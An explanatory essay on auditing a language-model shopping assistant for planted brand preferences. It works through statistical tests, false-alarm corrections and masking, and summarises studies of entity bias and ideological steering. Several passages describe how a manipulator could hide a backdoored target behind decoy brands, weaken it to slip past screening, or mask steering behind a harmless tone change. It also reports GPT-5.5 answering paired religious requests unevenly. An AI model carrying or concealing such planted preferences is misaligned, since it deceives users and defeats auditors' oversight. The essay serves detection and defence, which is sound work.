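An auditor who knows neither the planted preference nor its trigger may have to test a long list of candidates. Suppose a consumer group wants to check a shopping assistant built on a language model. The group lists 200 brands and 50 situations, such as furnishing a student flat or equipping an office, which makes 10,000 combinations. For each combination, it asks the assistant many times whether the brand is a good choice in that situation, and counts the replies that recommend the brand without mentioning an alternative.

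An untouched model would give such a reply 5% of the time. A manipulator has raised the rate to 15% for five brands, each in a single situation. The kettle brand is the true target, and the lamp, yoga mat, phone case and garlic press brands are decoys.

### False alarms and sample sizes

Each test puts the same question to the suspect model and a trusted model, then compares the two sets of replies, called arms. The counts will differ slightly by chance even if the models behave identically, so the auditor flags a combination only when the difference exceeds a threshold. With an error rate of 1%, the auditor should expect about 100 false alarms among the 9,995 combinations the manipulator left alone. If the audit also catches four of the five planted preferences, only about 4% of its flags are correct.

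The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm in the whole audit below 5%, the auditor gives each test an error rate of 0.05/10,000, or 0.0005%. A stricter test needs more replies. The number per arm is approximately

*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × (*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / (*q* − *p*)²

Here *p* and *q* are the two rates, 0.05 and 0.15. For an 80% chance of catching a real difference, called 80% power, *b* is 0.84. The value of *a* depends on the error rate. The figures below allow for differences in either direction, since a manipulator may want to harm a brand.

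| Error rate per test | *a* | Replies per arm | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.96 | 138 | 500 |
| 1% | 2.58 | 205 | 100 |
| 0.0005% | 4.56 | 512 | 0.05 |

The last test is 10,000 times stricter than the first but needs fewer than four times as many replies. The size of the planted effect matters almost as much as the strictness of the test. If the manipulator had raised the rate only to 10%, the last test would need about 1,600 replies per arm.

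With 512 replies per arm, the whole audit takes about 10.2 million replies. Open questions would need far fewer, because a reply to "Which brands should I consider for a student flat?" tests all 200 brands at once. Asking 50 open questions with 512 replies per arm takes 51,200 replies, and if the assistant names ten brands each time, the average brand appears in 5% of them. But the assistant may never mention an obscure brand unprompted, and the planted behaviour may appear only when the user names the brand.

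### Screening in two stages

Even when an auditor has to name each brand, screening can more than halve the number of replies needed. With 150 replies per arm and a lenient error rate of 10%, the first stage has a 90% chance of catching each planted preference, but it also lets through about 1,000 harmless combinations.

The auditor then collects new replies for the combinations that passed, since many passed by luck, and applies the Bonferroni correction to 1,000 tests instead of 10,000. About 500 replies per arm again give a 90% chance of catching each preference. The chance of passing both stages is 81%, about the same as before, but the total falls to 4 million replies, with 3 million in the first stage and 1 million in the second.

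Screening favours the strongest preferences, so a manipulator can hide the real target by making the preferences for false targets stronger. If the four false targets had a rate of 15% but the kettle only 10%, each false target would still have an 81% chance of passing both stages, while the kettle would have a chance of about 7%.

### Other corrections for many tests

The Bonferroni correction is strict because it guards against even one false alarm. An auditor who plans to check every finding may accept a few false alarms and control the false discovery rate instead. This rate is the share of an audit's flags that are false alarms, averaged over many audits. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which starts from each test's *p*-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The auditor sorts the *p*-values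 from smallest to largest and gives each a limit equal to its position in the list times the Bonferroni limit. The auditor then finds the last *p*-value within its limit and flags that test and every test before it in the list.

The table shows invented *p*-values for the five planted preferences, in millionths.

| Brand | *p*-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
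| Lamp | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Phone case | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Kettle | 12 | 5 | 15 |
| Yoga mat | 19 | 5 | 20 |
| Garlic press | 60 | 5 | 25 |

Bonferroni flags only the lamp and the phone case, while Benjamini-Hochberg also flags the kettle and the yoga mat. The false targets helped expose the true one here. Without the lamp and the phone case, the kettle would have been first in the list, with a limit of 5, and the procedure would have flagged nothing.

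Bonferroni can also be stricter than necessary when tests overlap. If the assistant usually names the same ten brands together, their results rise and fall together and amount to fewer than ten separate tests. Brain researchers, who test thousands of points in each scan, have the same problem. They use the max-statistic correction, which *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes. For the open questions, it would work as follows:

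1. Pool the replies to each question from both models, and deal them at random into two new arms.
2. Recalculate the difference for every brand and situation, and record only the largest.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
4. Set the threshold at the value that the largest difference exceeded in only 5% of the shuffles.

As *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, an audit contains a false alarm only if its largest chance result exceeds the threshold, so limiting how often that happens limits the risk of any false alarm across the audit. The auditor shuffles whole replies so that brands that appear together stay together. If the overlap between brands reduced 10,000 tests to the equivalent of 1,000, the auditor would need about 420 replies per arm instead of 512.

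Higher criticism answers a different question, which is whether the results as a whole contain too many anomalies. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, retell a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young scientist runs 250 tests and is excited that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested the score

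√*N* × (share of tests flagged − α) / √(α(1 − α))

where *N* is the number of tests and α the error rate. A score of 2 or more suggests that something real is present. The young scientist's score is −0.43. Donoho and Jin calculate the score at many error rates and take the highest. Because this gives chance more opportunities, the threshold for about 10,000 tests rises to roughly 3.2.

Suppose the manipulator had planted weak preferences in 250 scattered combinations, raising the rate from 5% to 10%. With 150 replies per arm, a test with a Bonferroni correction would on average flag fewer than one of them. But at an error rate of 1% per test, about 142 combinations would exceed the threshold instead of the 100 expected by chance, for a score of 4.2. The auditor could report that something had changed the model, but not which brands were involved, because about 98 of the 142 would be false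 alarms.

With only five planted preferences, higher criticism would do no better than looking at the single strongest result. Donoho and Jin (2004) proved in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* that the two methods work equally well when real effects are very rare. For 10,000 tests, their formula puts the threshold for "very rare" at about ten real effects, though the proof concerns much larger numbers of tests.

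If a weak preference covers many situations, the auditor can do better by pooling all 50 situations for each brand. This leaves 200 tests with 50 times as many replies in each, and a positive result still shows which brand is favored. Pooling would fail for the five narrow preferences, because a rise of ten points in one situation averages out to only 0.2 points across all 50.

### False targets are real findings

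All these corrections guard against findings that arise by chance. The assistant really does favour the lamp, the yoga mat, the phone case and the garlic press, so collecting more replies only makes those findings more certain. Even a perfect audit would end with five names and no statistical reason to single out any of them.

The auditor therefore has to rank the findings by who gains and how much. Suppose customers ask 100,000 questions a month that could lead to a recommendation of the kettle, and 500 that could lead to one of the garlic press. The same ten-point rise in recommendation rate would give the kettle maker 10,000 extra recommendations a month and the garlic press maker 50. The auditor can also ask which company had access to the training data or the serving software, and whether the other four findings make sense as its decoys. A kettle maker is more likely to use a lamp as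 a decoy than a rival's kettle, because promoting the rival's kettle would reduce its own sales.

Investigators can use such a ranking to decide where to look first, but it does not prove guilt. A manipulator could choose decoys that also have a lot to gain, or try to frame a competitor.

### Masking and repeated search

False targets can also prevent an audit from flagging anything. Suppose the auditor has no trusted model and compares the 200 brands with each other. Suppose also that all five planted preferences appear in the same situation, and that the other brands' rates average 5%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. Each brand's score is the distance between its rate and the average for all 200 brands, divided by the standard deviation for all 200. With 200 brands, a score above about 3.6 is significant.

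If the kettle alone had a rate of 15%, its score would be 3.83 and the auditor would find it. When all five brands have that rate, together they raise the average and the standard deviation, so each scores only 3.33 and the auditor misses them. This effect is called masking.

The remedy is to remove the highest-scoring brand, recalculate and search again. NIST's *Generalized ESD Test for Outliers* describes a version with a clear stopping rule. Before looking at the data, the auditor chooses the largest number of outliers to test for, such as ten, and the search always runs for that many steps. The number of outliers equals the number of the last step at which the highest score exceeded that step's limit.

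| Step | Planted brands remaining | Highest score | Above the limit of about 3.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.33 | No |
| 2 | 4 | 3.44 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 3.55 | No |
| 4 | 2 | 3.68 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 3.83 | Yes |

If no later step exceeds its limit, the auditor reports five outliers. An auditor who stopped at the first failure would have reported none. In a NIST example with 54 measurements, the first two steps do not exceed their limits but the third does, so the full search finds three outliers that stopping at the first failure would have missed.

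The opposite mistake is swamping, in which a test for too many outliers also flags harmless brands. NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test* still recommends setting the maximum number of outliers a little high, because the stopping rule gives some protection. It also warns that the test assumes a roughly normal distribution. If the data have a different shape, the test may detect that rather than an outlier. Using the median instead of the average would also reduce masking, since five brands out of 200 barely change the median.

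Open questions can cause another kind of masking. If the assistant names only a few brands, a strongly promoted lamp brand could crowd out a weakly promoted one. The auditor can ask for recommendations that exclude the brands already found and see which ones replace them.

### Biases that nobody planted

Models that nobody has manipulated also favour some names over others, and these ordinary biases act as decoys even though nobody planted them. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) describes the largest audit of these biases, which tested 16 open models on 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries and territories, in English, Russian and Chinese.

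Their method swaps names in sentences that already contain the answer. In one sentence, a country's plan made funding claims that collapsed when partners asked for proof, and the model has to judge whether the country is credible. The right answer is no, whichever country the sentence names. For each sentence, the researchers calculated how favourable the model's judgement of each name was, subtracted the average over all names and divided by the standard deviation. They averaged the results over about 1,000 sentences per task. With four tasks for each kind of name and four ways of wording the instructions, this produced 1.9 billion data points.

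Google scored +0.82, Microsoft +0.69 and the Venezuelan oil company PDVSA −0.59. Among politicians, Jacinda Ardern scored +0.55 and Donald Trump −0.87. Models generally favoured left-wing politicians over right-wing ones and Western companies over those from poorer regions. Even with one model, one task and one language, chance would typically move an average over 1,000 sentences by only about 0.03, so biases this large would remain significant after any correction for multiple testing.

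Some ordinary biases even seem to activate only under certain conditions. Israel's average score was +0.15 on three tasks but −0.43 when the model had to judge whether a country had broken international law. An auditor who saw this in a single model could easily mistake it for a planted preference with a narrow trigger. Elbouanani and colleagues attribute the biases mainly to training data, because similar patterns appeared in models from different companies.

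The audit used artificial sentences, but their scores correlated strongly with scores from real news, social media posts and financial text. It covered only tasks in which the model chooses a label, so the biases may differ in free conversation. Minor wording changes also affected the scores.

### Reference models and matched controls

The auditor should test whether the suspect model's rate for each brand differs from the base model's rate for the same brand, rather than from the average rate across brands. This removes many of these false leads.

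A small planted boost is harder to detect for a brand that the model already recommends often, because counts vary most when the rate is near 50%. Distinguishing 45% from 55% with the full Bonferroni correction takes about 1,450 replies per arm, nearly three times as many as distinguishing 5% from 15%.

One reference model is rarely enough, because clean fine-tuning changes preferences too. Several clean fine-tunes show how much variation is normal, as they did in Khilar's search for triggers. Models from other companies can also help, because a preference that many of them share probably comes from common training data, though someone could have poisoned that data.

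An auditor who has no reference model can compare a service with an earlier version of itself. Kröger and Barkett (2025) tested a way to detect ideological steering using only a chatbot's replies in *Don't Change My View*. The auditor asks a few general questions about a subject such as religion, and asks them again later. The auditor then represents the meaning of each reply in numbers, averages them for each date, and measures how similar the two averages are. Shuffling the replies to each question between the dates many times shows how often chance alone would make the averages at least as different.

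Kröger and Barkett simulated steering by adding instructions to the system prompt, for example to hold Christian beliefs. Detection accuracy was between 95% and 100% across their experiments. In one experiment, the instructions told the model to believe a conspiracy theory but not mention it, and the questions were about politics in general. The test still detected at least 61 of the 62 altered prompts for each of the three models. Across all experiments, it raised five false alarms in 196 comparisons where nothing had changed.

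This test does not require a list of targets, so decoys would only give it more to detect. But it shows only that something changed. Earlier work on the same test found that even fixing a typo in the system prompt can trigger it. A company could hide steering by introducing it alongside a harmless change of tone and blaming the alarm on the tone. The experiments also covered only changes to the system prompt, and the test cannot detect a preference that was there from the start.

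An auditor can use matched controls without a reference model or an earlier version of the model. The politician swap test was one example. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 50 pairs of political topics, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, by giving models the same request about both sides of each pair. GPT-5.5 wrote a long, forceful critique of Christianity when asked, but it declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms. Either reply might seem defensible alone, so an auditor has to compare them to see the bias.

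A language model judge gave each model two scores. Sentiment consistency measures whether the two replies in a pair use similar rhetoric, based on a list of 38 manipulative techniques. Helpfulness consistency measures how fully the model answers. Phan and colleagues use both because a model could seem balanced by being evasive about everything, or seem helpful by arguing whatever the user wants. GPT-5.5 scored 38% for sentiment and 76% for helpfulness. The best commercial model in the test, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47% and 88%.

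The helpfulness score is an average over separate replies, so a middling score could mean that a model is half-helpful to everyone, or very helpful to one side and unhelpful to the other. An auditor looking for steering should report the two sides separately. Paired prompts are also vulnerable to decoys. If a manipulator planted the same hostility towards both members of a pair, the rhetoric would remain balanced, and only a comparison with other topics would reveal the problem. Phan and colleagues studied political bias of any origin, so their scores cannot show whether anyone planted it.

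### What outputs cannot show

A well-designed audit can establish that an assistant favours the kettle, but as Camargo showed, an auditor cannot determine the cause from outputs alone. Comparing the assistant with a reference model does not fully solve this. If the auditor runs the reference model on their own computer but queries the suspect model through a company's website, any difference could come from the website's software rather than the model.

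The same service may also behave differently by date, region or type of account. An audit with millions of replies could take days, and the company might update the system halfway through. If the auditor had finished one arm before starting the other, they could mistake the update's effect for a preference. Mixing the two arms in random order prevents this, and recording the date and account for each reply lets others check the result. Camargo also suggests asking the assistant to compare A with B as often as B with A, because favouring whichever brand comes first could otherwise look like steering.

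An auditor needs more than the outputs to find the cause. Camargo proposes that companies run their models on hardware that produces a signed record of the weights, settings and serving software in use. Auditors could then check whether a company ran the system it had declared. The record would not show whether that system was fair or who had planted a preference in the weights.

Questioning a model may also fail to identify the true target. A kettle maker using the lamp as a decoy could plant the same two preferences as a lamp maker using the kettle as a decoy. The two models would then give the same answers to every question, so only outside evidence could show which product was the true target.
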